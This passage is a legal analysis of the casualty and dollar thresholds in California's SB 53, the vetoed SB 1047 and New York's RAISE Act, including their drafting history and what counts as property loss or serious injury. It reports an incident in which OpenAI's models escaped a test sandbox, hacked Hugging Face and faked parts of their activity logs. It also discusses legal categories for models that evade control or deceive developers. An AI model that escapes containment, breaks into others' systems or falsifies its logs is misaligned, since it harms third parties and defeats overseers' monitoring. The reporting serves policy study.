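# Death tolls and dollar figures in legal definitions of critical AI harm

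## What does a harm threshold do in an AI safety law?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) treats a risk from an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model as catastrophic when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage more than $1 billion worth of property. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had its own version called "critical harm".

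A harm threshold is the amount of death, injury or loss at which a legal definition begins to apply. The threshold in SB 53 has a casualty test, based on the number of people killed or seriously injured, and a dollar test, based on the value of property lost or damaged. Passing either test is enough, and the Act has no rule for adding one to the other. An incident that killed 51 people and damaged nothing would meet the threshold, as would one that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fail both tests, though many people would think it worse than the incident that hurt nobody.

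Computing power and revenue, not the harm threshold, determine which companies the law covers. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training and the developer's later modifications. A company that has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. Most of the Act's requirements apply only to companies that meet both the computing and revenue conditions, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out shortly after the signing. At the time, outside analysts thought that only a few models had passed the computing threshold.

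### The number inside a longer test

The figures are one condition among several. The risk must be foreseeable and material, which excludes the far-fetched and the trivial. The developer's own activity (developing, storing, using or deploying the model) must contribute materially to the harm, and the harm must arise from a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of three things:

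- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

To fall within the definition, an incident must meet the casualty or dollar threshold and also involve weapons help, autonomous crime or loss of control. Wharton's *SB 53*, an explainer from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, misreads these as four separate ways to meet the definition, which greatly changes what it covers. Suppose that a frontier model evades its developer's control but could at worst delete some files. The possible harm is far too small to meet the definition. Or suppose that engineers at a chemical plant rely on a model's faulty calculation and the resulting explosion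 kills 60 people. This meets the casualty threshold, but the accident still falls outside the definition because the model did not help build a weapon, commit a crime on its own or evade control.

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a September hearing, explains why the Act lists particular kinds of conduct. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto had advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee's staff argued that each listed kind of conduct had required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. Following the same reasoning, the Act excludes information that a model repeats from public sources in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It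 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

### Risk looks ahead, an incident looks back

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk can exist before anyone has been harmed, because the definition depends on whether a model could contribute to losses above the threshold in a single incident. The law uses a separate term, "critical safety incident", for events that have already happened. A frontier developer must report these to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

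The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident and applies the harm threshold differently to each. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about is reportable, and there the figures apply directly. Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numerical values that training produces) is reportable if it results in one death or bodily injury, such as a broken arm, and so is loss of control of a model. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to draw out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A company can therefore face a catastrophic risk without having an incident to report.

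A serious incident can fall outside all of these categories. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. He was referring to the law's whole definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control meets that definition if it causes a single injury, but nobody had reported one.

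KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave a further reason, that the Act excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. This reason is less certain, because the exclusion applies only to the deception category and covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks at least close to what the deception category describes.

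### From the definition to a published framework

The main duty in SB 53 is to publish a safety framework. A company with $2 billion in revenue that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations exceeds the law's revenue and compute thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a framework even if its model turned out to be harmless, because the harm threshold plays no part in this classification.

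The company must then write, publish and comply with what the Act calls a frontier AI framework, which documents its protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The harm threshold first enters here, as part of the definition of catastrophic risk, and sets the size of disaster the framework has to address. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the company defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk.

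The statute describes an outcome in the world, but the company can only test a model. The Act leaves the company to decide how to turn "more than 50 people" into something it can observe, such as whether the model can guide an untrained person through the hard stages of producing a pathogen. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires specific tests, so it is unclear how much testing a company must do to comply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its framework under the Act in December 2025. The framework covers cyber offence, the four classes of weapon, and sabotage and loss of control by AI systems, and uses a tiered system to evaluate a model's capabilities in each area.

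The framework must also describe how the company applies mitigations after the assessment, and how it reviews whether they are adequate when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. If it fails to publish these documents or departs from its own framework, the state Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General cannot sue under SB 53 merely because a model poses a catastrophic risk, so a company that found such a risk, described it honestly and followed its own published procedure would have complied.

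For this purpose, the exact figure probably matters little in some fields and more in others. A model able to help someone release a dangerous pathogen would be a concern whether the threshold was 50 casualties or 500, and a developer would run much the same tests. Cyberattacks vary more in scale, so whether the threshold is $200 million or $1 billion could well change which attacks a developer thinks it must plan for.

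### The legal jobs a threshold can do

Disclosure is only one use for a harm threshold. A legislature can attach the same words to quite different consequences:

- It can trigger disclosure, as in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples.
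- It can forbid release. SB 1047, in the Assembly committee's summary, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk or could enable critical harm.
- It can ground a penalty, so that a company pays when harm passes the line. A penalty need not work this way. The committee describes fines under SB 1047 of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for repeat offences, and the harms that could attract them included any death, bodily harm or damage to property.
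- It can limit liability, for example by shielding a developer from lawsuits over harm above the line if it had published a framework beforehand.
- It can permit an emergency order to hold back or withdraw a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that government have the authority to block or deter the deployment of a model that poses catastrophic risks. A statute granting such a power needs some test of when the danger is grave enough, and a harm threshold is one candidate.

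Who applies the threshold, and when, depends on what the law uses it for. For disclosure, the developer forecasts the harm, and the immediate result of guessing too high is extra paperwork. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and public bodies check the claims. For a ban or an emergency order, an official makes the forecast, and a mistake in either direction has serious consequences. In a lawsuit, the harm has already happened, so a court can count the injured and value the damage, but it is too late to prevent it. Wharton's explainer gives this as one argument for acting in advance, since the stakes in a catastrophe may be too high to rely on civil actions alone.

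### Harm below the line

Falling short of the threshold does not make an act lawful. It means only that this particular definition does not apply. SB 53 provides that its duties are cumulative with those under other law, and that it does not limit any existing rights or remedies. The families of 40 people who died in an AI-related incident could still sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, and prosecutors could still bring charges if someone had committed a crime. (The Act does displace one group of rules: those that cities and counties adopted from January 2025 onwards specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.)

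After the Hugging Face hack, for example, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, although the Office of Emergency Services found nothing reportable. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, how the authorities would treat the same intrusion if a foreign state had carried it out on purpose. He thought it would probably be a criminal violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That example assumed intent, and it is much less clear how a criminal statute applies to a company whose software broke in without being instructed to. This would be just as unclear if SB 53 contained no figure.

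Legislators choose whether other law stays available. Anthropic has argued that a federal safety regime should not displace state statutory or common-law claims outside the specific functions Congress chooses to take over.

### Why write a number at all

A numerical threshold lets the legislature set the scale of harm in the statute, instead of leaving regulators and courts to interpret the word "catastrophic" case by case. Elected members vote on that scale, and an official cannot later stretch the term to cover minor harm to a company's customers or narrow it to mean the end of civilisation. Because New York's definition matches California's, a developer can also assess its model once against one scale, whereas two states that used only the word "catastrophic" could come to interpret it differently.

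Predictability is the reason that comes closest to being stated in the record. The Act requires the Department of Technology to review its definitions of frontier developer and frontier model each year, and to aim for definitions that a company can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. Those aims concern computing power and revenue, which a company can measure. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, asked for a "brightline threshold" in the bill's whistleblower protections and called the language there "inherently subjective". The definition already included the figures of 50 people and $1 billion when they wrote this. Their complaint has some force, because the figures make only one element of the definition exact. "Foreseeable", "material" and "meaningful human oversight" remain open to dispute,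 and forecasting casualties also takes judgement.

A numerical threshold is also arbitrary. No one can explain why 51 serious injuries amount to a catastrophe and 50 do not, and a company near the threshold has a reason to argue about the estimate instead of the danger. The figures can become outdated, too. They are not among the definitions that the Department of Technology must review, so updating them depends on the legislature acting on its own initiative.

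The larger problem is that thresholds set in deaths or dollars miss other kinds of harm. A break-in at another company's servers may injure nobody and destroy nothing, yet still be the clearest warning that a model has escaped control. In August 2026 OpenAI itself asked for changes to SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as bypassing a third party's security controls and compromising its confidential information. This definition is based on conduct, with no casualty or dollar test. It closely fits the Hugging Face hack, but would also fit an intrusion that exposed one confidential file. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

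## What do the California and New York texts say, and how did their figures change?

Legislators in California and New York wrote four different harm thresholds between March 2024 and July 2025, before both states settled on more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. The dollar threshold doubled from $500 million. The casualty threshold began as "mass casualties", with no number, then became roughly 100 people, and was later halved. The conduct required of a model also changed, and the legal consequence went from a ban on release to a duty to publish.

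### SB 1047 and "mass casualties"

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to what it called covered models, defined mainly by the same computing figure of 10^26 operations that SB 53 later used. The version of 20 March 2024, which staff analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), placed its figures inside a definition of "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if someone could use it to enable one of four harms, and if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model:

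- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, resulting in mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Weapons therefore had only a casualty test, while cyberattacks and autonomous crime had only a dollar test. A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed 300 people and cost $50 million to repair would have failed the dollar test, and the deaths would have counted only if a court accepted them under the catch-all at the end of the list. A radiological device that contaminated a port at a cost of $2 billion but injured few people would have failed the casualty test and also depended on the catch-all.

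This version applied the definition before a model was trained. A developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. The developer had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury and send it to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make the determination had to install safeguards, including a way to shut the model down, and could not begin training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

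The list had changed by June. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, gives the list as the definition of "critical harm", a phrase that had appeared elsewhere in the March version. The June draft added the words "mass casualties or" before the $500 million figure for cyberattacks and for autonomous conduct, so either mass casualties or that much damage was enough. The hospital attack would now have counted on its deaths alone. Weapons still had only a casualty test, so the contaminated port still depended on the catch-all. The draft also narrowed autonomous conduct from anything criminal to serious or violent felonies, and it let the damage from cyberattacks accumulate over several related incidents.

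The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept the June figures but again changed which conduct counted. A cyberattack counted if the model carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for it, so the definition covered human hackers following a model's plan. Autonomous conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. It also had to amount to a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, though the crime no longer had to be a serious or violent felony.

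The final bill defined "computing cluster" and "advanced persistent threat" but not "mass casualties", so a court could have set the threshold at ten people or a thousand. The dollar threshold was much more precise. From January 2026, the state would have adjusted the $500 million figure for inflation every year, to the nearest $100, using California's consumer price index.

Secondary accounts of the bill are not always reliable on these points. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an undated guide to a late version, gives only dollar figures for the cyberattack and autonomous-conduct parts. A reader would conclude that deaths alone, however many, could not bring a cyberattack under the main definition. That was true of the March version but not of the text that passed.

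The bill used "critical harm" mainly in a prohibition. A developer could not release a covered model, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such a harm. Developers also had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, maintain the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The Attorney General could seek injunctions and damages as well as fines.

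Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Assembly committee's *CalCompute* (2025) quotes a passage of his veto message in which he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In that passage he did not criticize the $500 million figure or the vagueness of "mass casualties".

### New York puts a number on casualties

New York's RAISE Act had a numerical casualty test from the start. The bill that the New York State Senate printed in March 2025 defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. Those figures had not changed when the legislature passed the bill, on 12 June 2025 according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Before passage, legislators did remove the introduced bill's third-party audit requirement and whistleblower protections,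 according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The passed text also drops "creation" from the March definition, which covered harm resulting from a developer's "creation, use, storage, or release" of a model. This probably makes little practical difference, because a model is unlikely to cause harm unless someone stores, uses or releases it.

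The passed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), listed two routes to critical harm. One was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other was a model acting with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Meeting either test was enough for both routes, so the contaminated port would have qualified on its cost alone.

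The RAISE Act's threshold was clearer than SB 1047's and in some respects narrower. It had no catch-all for comparable harms. It also had no separate category for cyberattacks, so hacking counted only when a model did it unsupervised. A gang that used a model's precise instructions to bring down a power grid would have caused critical harm under SB 1047, if the losses were large enough, but not under the RAISE Act.

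New York also added a rule that harm inflicted by a person would count as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. People carry out most attacks with weapons, so the rule would have governed most weapons cases. "Probable consequence" is a demanding standard, because releasing a model may well make a terrorist attack easier, but an attack is seldom the probable result.

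The RAISE Act as passed used this definition much as SB 1047 had. A large developer could not deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, apart from training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban would have covered a company that kept a dangerous model for its own engineers. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's limits of 10% and 30% of computing cost come to the same amounts for a model at that bill's $100 million minimum.

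### SB 53 goes from 100 people to 50

While the RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature, Wiener's second bill was moving through the California Assembly with nearly the same figures. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the version of 8 July 2025 set the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". The harm had to arise from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct involving a "dangerous capability". The four dangerous capabilities were giving expert-level help with a weapon, conducting or assisting in a cyberattack, committing certain serious crimes with limited human intervention, and evading control.

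The July bill contained no ban on release, but if deploying a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to publish its reasons for going ahead, how it reached the decision, and the limitations of the assessments behind it. The final Act omits this requirement.

The casualty test had fallen to more than 50 people by the 5 September version. The dollar test stayed at more than $1 billion, but the loss was now defined as "damage to, or loss of, property". The Assembly committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill since July to answer its opponents. For example, they had dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list omits the halving of the casualty test, which broadened the definition.

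The death figure fell, but the conduct requirements tightened, so the definition as a whole did not become broader. Suppose criminals use a model to write malware, attack a city's water system with it, and kill 120 people. The July text covered this because the model assisted in a cyberattack and more than 100 people died. The September text covers only a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Although 120 deaths is more than twice the new figure, the incident falls outside the definition unless the model also evaded someone's control.

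Arson is another example. The July version included any "serious or violent felony", a category that covers arson in California. The final version, from September, instead names murder, assault, extortion and theft. A model that started fires on its own and destroyed $2 billion of buildings would have met the July definition. Under the September definition, a prosecutor or regulator would also have to find a cyberattack, a loss of control or one of the named crimes in the same events.

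The September text also covers only "a single incident", whereas in July a fraud made up of many thefts could qualify as one scheme or course of conduct. The drafters narrowed the definition of reportable incidents too. Unauthorised access to a model's weights was reportable under the July text even if no one was hurt, but under the September text it had to result in death or bodily injury.

Newsom signed the bill with these figures on 29 September. The California Legislature enacted the definition twice, because the whistleblower protections in the Labor Code have their own copy. The figures are identical, but the Labor Code version refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. It can therefore protect an employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic risk from a model below the computing threshold, even though the company does not have to publish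 a framework for that model.

SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figure for inflation, but the final Act does not. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today, so the dollar test will gradually become easier to meet while the casualty test stays the same.

Even the committee's synopses misstate the casualty test by leaving out serious injuries, which both versions of the bill count. The July synopsis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 100 deaths, and the September synopsis as those that would result in more than 50. An incident that killed five people and seriously injured 60 would meet the Act's test but not the September synopsis's.

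### New York adopts California's definition

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to the AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The act's contents could still change after she signed it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) describes the state's practice of chapter amendments, in which the governor signs a bill in return for the legislature's agreement to pass a second bill with the changes she wants. No formal rule obliges the legislature to pass the second bill, but it has not yet gone back on such a deal. Hochul has used chapter amendments to change roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her.

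The RAISE Act's second bill was the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. The New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026) lists it as chapter 96 of that year's laws. The bill repealed the entire earlier article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. The term "critical harm" became "catastrophic risk", and the thresholds changed from 100 or more people to more than 50, and from at least $1 billion to more than $1 billion. The kinds of conduct and the exclusions also match California's almost word for word.

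The amended law applies from 1 January 2027, as PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* notes. (The 2025 text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was about 19 March 2026. On paper, then, the old definition may have been in force for about a week before the amendment.)

The largest change is that the amended Act no longer prohibits a developer from deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Instead, it copies SB 53's requirement that developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the section on violations no longer mentions injunctions. "Deploy" now means making a model available to others, so it no longer covers a company's own use, but the framework must still address the risks of internal use.

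New York still bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. These requirements apply even if the model is harmless.

The amendments also narrowed New York's definition of reportable incidents. The 2025 text required developers to report certain events within 72 hours, such as a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which California's emergency office found not to be reportable under SB 53, might well have qualified. The amended Act keeps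 the 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days, but applies it to California's four kinds of critical safety incident.

New York's figures are more open to revision than California's in one respect. From 2028, the new office must publish an annual report that includes any updates it recommends to the Act, which could include a different casualty or dollar test. California's annual review does not cover the figures.

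Illinois enacted a third state law on frontier models, SB 315, in July 2026. Its figures need to come from the enacted text, because New York's first version shared California's aims but used different figures.

### The versions side by side

The table gives each version of the threshold in order of date. "Weapon" means a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

| Text and date | Casualty test | Dollar test | Wording of the loss | Conduct required | Main legal consequence |
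|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 20 March 2024 | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime only | "Damage" | Weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; autonomous crime; comparable threats | Certification before training; no training or release at unreasonable risk |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties", for all three named kinds of conduct | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime only | "Damage" | As in March, but autonomous crime limited to serious or violent felonies | No commercial or public use or release at unreasonable risk |
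| SB 1047, passed August 2024, vetoed September 2024 | As in June | As in June, with yearly inflation adjustment from 2026 | "Damage" | Weapon; cyberattack by a model or on its precise instructions; crime with limited human oversight; comparable harms | No release or operational use at unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | "Damages to rights in money or property" | Weapon; crime with no meaningful human intervention | No deployment at unreasonable risk; penalties up to $10 million, then $30 million |
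| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Damage to rights in money or property" | Expert help with a weapon; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; listed crimes with limited human intervention; evading control | Publication and incident reporting; penalty unspecified |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025, signed 29 September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Damage to, or loss of, property" | Expert help with a weapon; unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evading control | Publication and incident reporting; penalties up to $1 million |
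| RAISE Act as amended, signed March 2026, applies from January 2027 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Damage to, or loss of, property" | Same as SB 53 | Publication, registration and incident reporting; penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### Where a few words change the result

In July 2025 both states' bills set thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, but only New York's covered harm at exactly those figures. It applied to serious injury to "100 or more" people or "at least" $1 billion in damage, while California's required "more than" each figure. The difference would rarely matter to a court counting casualties after the event, but forecasts tend to use round numbers. A developer that estimated "100 casualties" or "$1 billion in losses" would have been describing a critical harm under New York's bill but not quite a catastrophic risk under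 California's.

Because the current wording is "more than 50", New York's lowest qualifying number fell from 100 to 51, not to 50.

The required link between the model and the harm also changed. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act required that the harm be "caused or materially enabled", while the current laws refer to a risk that the developer's activity will "materially contribute" to it. The newer phrase looks easier to satisfy, because an activity can contribute to a harm without making it possible. No court has ruled on the difference yet.

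"Critical harm" and "catastrophic risk" also treat probability differently. Critical harm is an event, so the bills that used it needed a separate standard, "unreasonable risk", to set how likely the event had to be before a company must hold a model back. Judging whether a risk is unreasonable usually involves weighing it against the benefits of the activity and the cost of precautions. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a probability standard, because the risk must be "foreseeable and material". That standard does not involve weighing benefits, which suits a disclosure law, because a company can have a catastrophic risk to report even if releasing the model is reasonable overall.

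The exclusions for public information matter most for models that give advice. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model, including AI systems below the bill's computing and cost thresholds. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exclude information only if it is available from a source other than a *foundation model*, a much wider class that includes many small systems. If a small, free model already gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent, and no book or website does, a developer could have relied on that fact under SB 1047 but cannot under either current law. The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 had no exclusion for public information.

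## What counts towards fifty people or a billion dollars?

No court has yet interpreted the harm threshold in SB 53 or in either version of the RAISE Act, so a developer has to decide from the wording which losses and injuries count. For a cyberattack, that choice can change the total severalfold, because victims often lose more from interrupted business and emergency work than from ruined equipment. Similar wording in insurance, criminal and injury law offers some guidance, but a court would not have to follow it here.

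### Three descriptions of a loss

SB 1047 counted "damage" without specifying damage to what. The word could mean physical destruction or any financial harm, but the rest of the definition favours the wider meaning. For a model acting on its own, the California Legislature required at least $500 million of "damage" from conduct that resulted in death, great bodily injury, "property damage, or property loss". The drafters used "damage" for the total but the narrower "property damage" for a result of the conduct, and courts usually assume that different words in one provision have different meanings. If a model had wiped a company's servers, the sales lost while they were down would probably have counted.

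The first RAISE Act counted "damages to rights in money or property". In law, "damages" normally means the sum that would compensate for a loss, which is broad, but the word "rights" limits it. A hospital has a right to payment for operations it has already performed, but not to the fees of patients who might have booked next month, so those fees would have been hard to count.

SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property", and the amended RAISE Act uses the same words. Both define property as "tangible or intangible", which covers money in a bank account, a patent or a debt, and probably software and data. Lost revenue is the hardest case, because a factory that stands idle for a week loses income but still has its machines, and future sales are not yet anyone's property.

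Property insurance has produced many disputes of this kind. In 2024 the California Supreme Court considered a venue operator's claim for lost income and held that the presence of the coronavirus on the premises did not generally amount to "direct physical loss or damage to property". That decision is an imperfect guide to SB 53, which omits the words "direct physical" and includes intangible property. The Act also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A judge might accept that a company loses property when it cannot use its systems for a month, but a careful developer would not assume so.

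A ransom counts under any of the three wordings, because money is property and a victim who pays $22 million has lost that amount. Clean-up costs count when they are for repairs, since courts commonly measure damage to a thing by the cost of restoring it. Other spending after an attack, such as legal advice or checks on machines that turn out to be clean, fits "damage" better than "damage to property".

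Whether an attack on data counts as property damage depends largely on whether the attacker erases the data or copies it. An owner whose only copy is erased has lost intangible property. If the data is copied, the owner still has it and has lost only control over who else does. Losing that control can destroy most of a trade secret's value, so a court could well find damage to property. When patients' medical records are copied, the injury is mainly to privacy, which none of the three texts mentions.

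The table gives the most likely reading of each wording.

| Kind of loss | SB 1047: "damage" | First RAISE Act: "damages to rights in money or property" | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act: "damage to, or loss of, property" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost during an outage | Probably counts | Counts for sums already owed; doubtful for future sales | Doubtful |
| Ransom | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Repair of machines and software | Counts | Counts | Counts |
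| Legal advice, precautionary checks, credit monitoring | Probably counts | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Erasure of data | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| Copying of trade secrets | Probably counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Copying of personal data | Arguable | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Fall in share price | Arguable | Arguable | Excluded |

### Why a fall in share price does not count

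SB 53 expressly leaves a drop in the value of a company's shares out of its dollar test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the exemptions that legislators added to address opponents' concerns. New York's amended Act has the same exclusion, according to a guide to the law from IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher.

Without the exclusion for lost share value, the billion-dollar threshold would be easy to reach. If hackers embarrass a company worth $200 billion and its shares fall by 1%, investors have lost $2 billion on paper, even if the company spends only $5 million on repairs and the shares recover within a month. Counting the fall would also count some losses twice, since shares fall partly because investors expect repair bills and lawsuits.

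The exclusion is also fairly weak evidence that "loss of property" could include lost revenue. Legislators needed the exclusion only if a purely financial loss of value could otherwise count as loss of property, but drafters often exclude things out of caution.

The exclusion is also narrow. It covers a fall in the value of shares but not their theft, and it does not mention bonds or cryptocurrency. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. A similar theft by a frontier model acting alone would pass SB 53's dollar test, even if nobody was hurt and no equipment was damaged.

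### How badly hurt is "serious"?

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act defines "serious injury". The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) contains sixteen definitions, but none of them covers the term. SB 1047 instead used "mass casualties" for its threshold and "great bodily injury", an established term in California criminal law, for the results of a model's conduct.

Other laws offer several possible definitions of serious injury. California's workplace safety law counts an injury as serious if it requires a hospital stay for more than observation or tests, or involves an amputation, the loss of an eye or serious disfigurement. The state's battery law lists concussion, loss of consciousness and broken bones as examples of serious bodily injury. New York's Insurance Law includes any fracture in its definition of "serious injury", which determines who can sue after a car accident.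 The Empire Center, a think tank in Albany, wants legislators to make even that definition more objective. New York's criminal law is stricter and requires a substantial risk of death or lasting harm.

Suppose terrorists release chlorine with a model's help, killing four people, and another 55 spend two nights being treated in hospital before recovering fully. Under the standard in California's workplace law, 59 people are dead or seriously injured, which is enough to pass the casualty test, but under the standard in New York's criminal law the count could be as low as four. The two states' AI laws use identical words, but each state's courts would naturally look to their own precedents.

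It is also unclear whether psychological harm counts. SB 53 uses "serious injury" in the threshold, "bodily injury" in the list of reportable incidents and "serious physical injury" in the rule on 24-hour warnings. Because the threshold omits "bodily" and "physical", a court could conclude that it also covers severe psychological trauma. That would matter after a terrorist attack, when many more people may develop lasting psychological illness than suffer physical wounds.

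### One incident or many

Under SB 53 the deaths or losses must arise from "a single incident", but the Act does not define where one incident ends and the next begins. Insurers have disputed the same question for decades. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disagreed over whether two aircraft hitting two towers made one "occurrence" or two, with billions of dollars of cover at stake. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, depending on the policy wording.

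Suppose a cyberattack costs 300 clinics $4 million each, or $1.2 billion in all. If one self-spreading program does all the damage, this is surely one incident, and it passes the dollar test if the losses are of the right kind. If a model breaks into the clinics one by one over six months, using different methods, there are probably 300 incidents, each below half a per cent of the threshold. SB 1047 would have combined these because it covered a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have done the same through the phrase "scheme or course of conduct". Legislators later removed that phrase, and a court might take this as a sign that they did not want linked attacks combined.

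A loss of control may be an exception. Evading a developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, so a model's escape can itself be the incident. If one escaped model attacked 300 clinics, all the losses would arise from the escape, and a court could reasonably add them up. If criminals had instead set a model to carry out the same 300 attacks without supervision, the losses would be harder to combine.

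The wording sets no time limit on the harm. Someone who dies of poisoning ten years after the incident still counts if the death arises from it.

### How much the model must contribute

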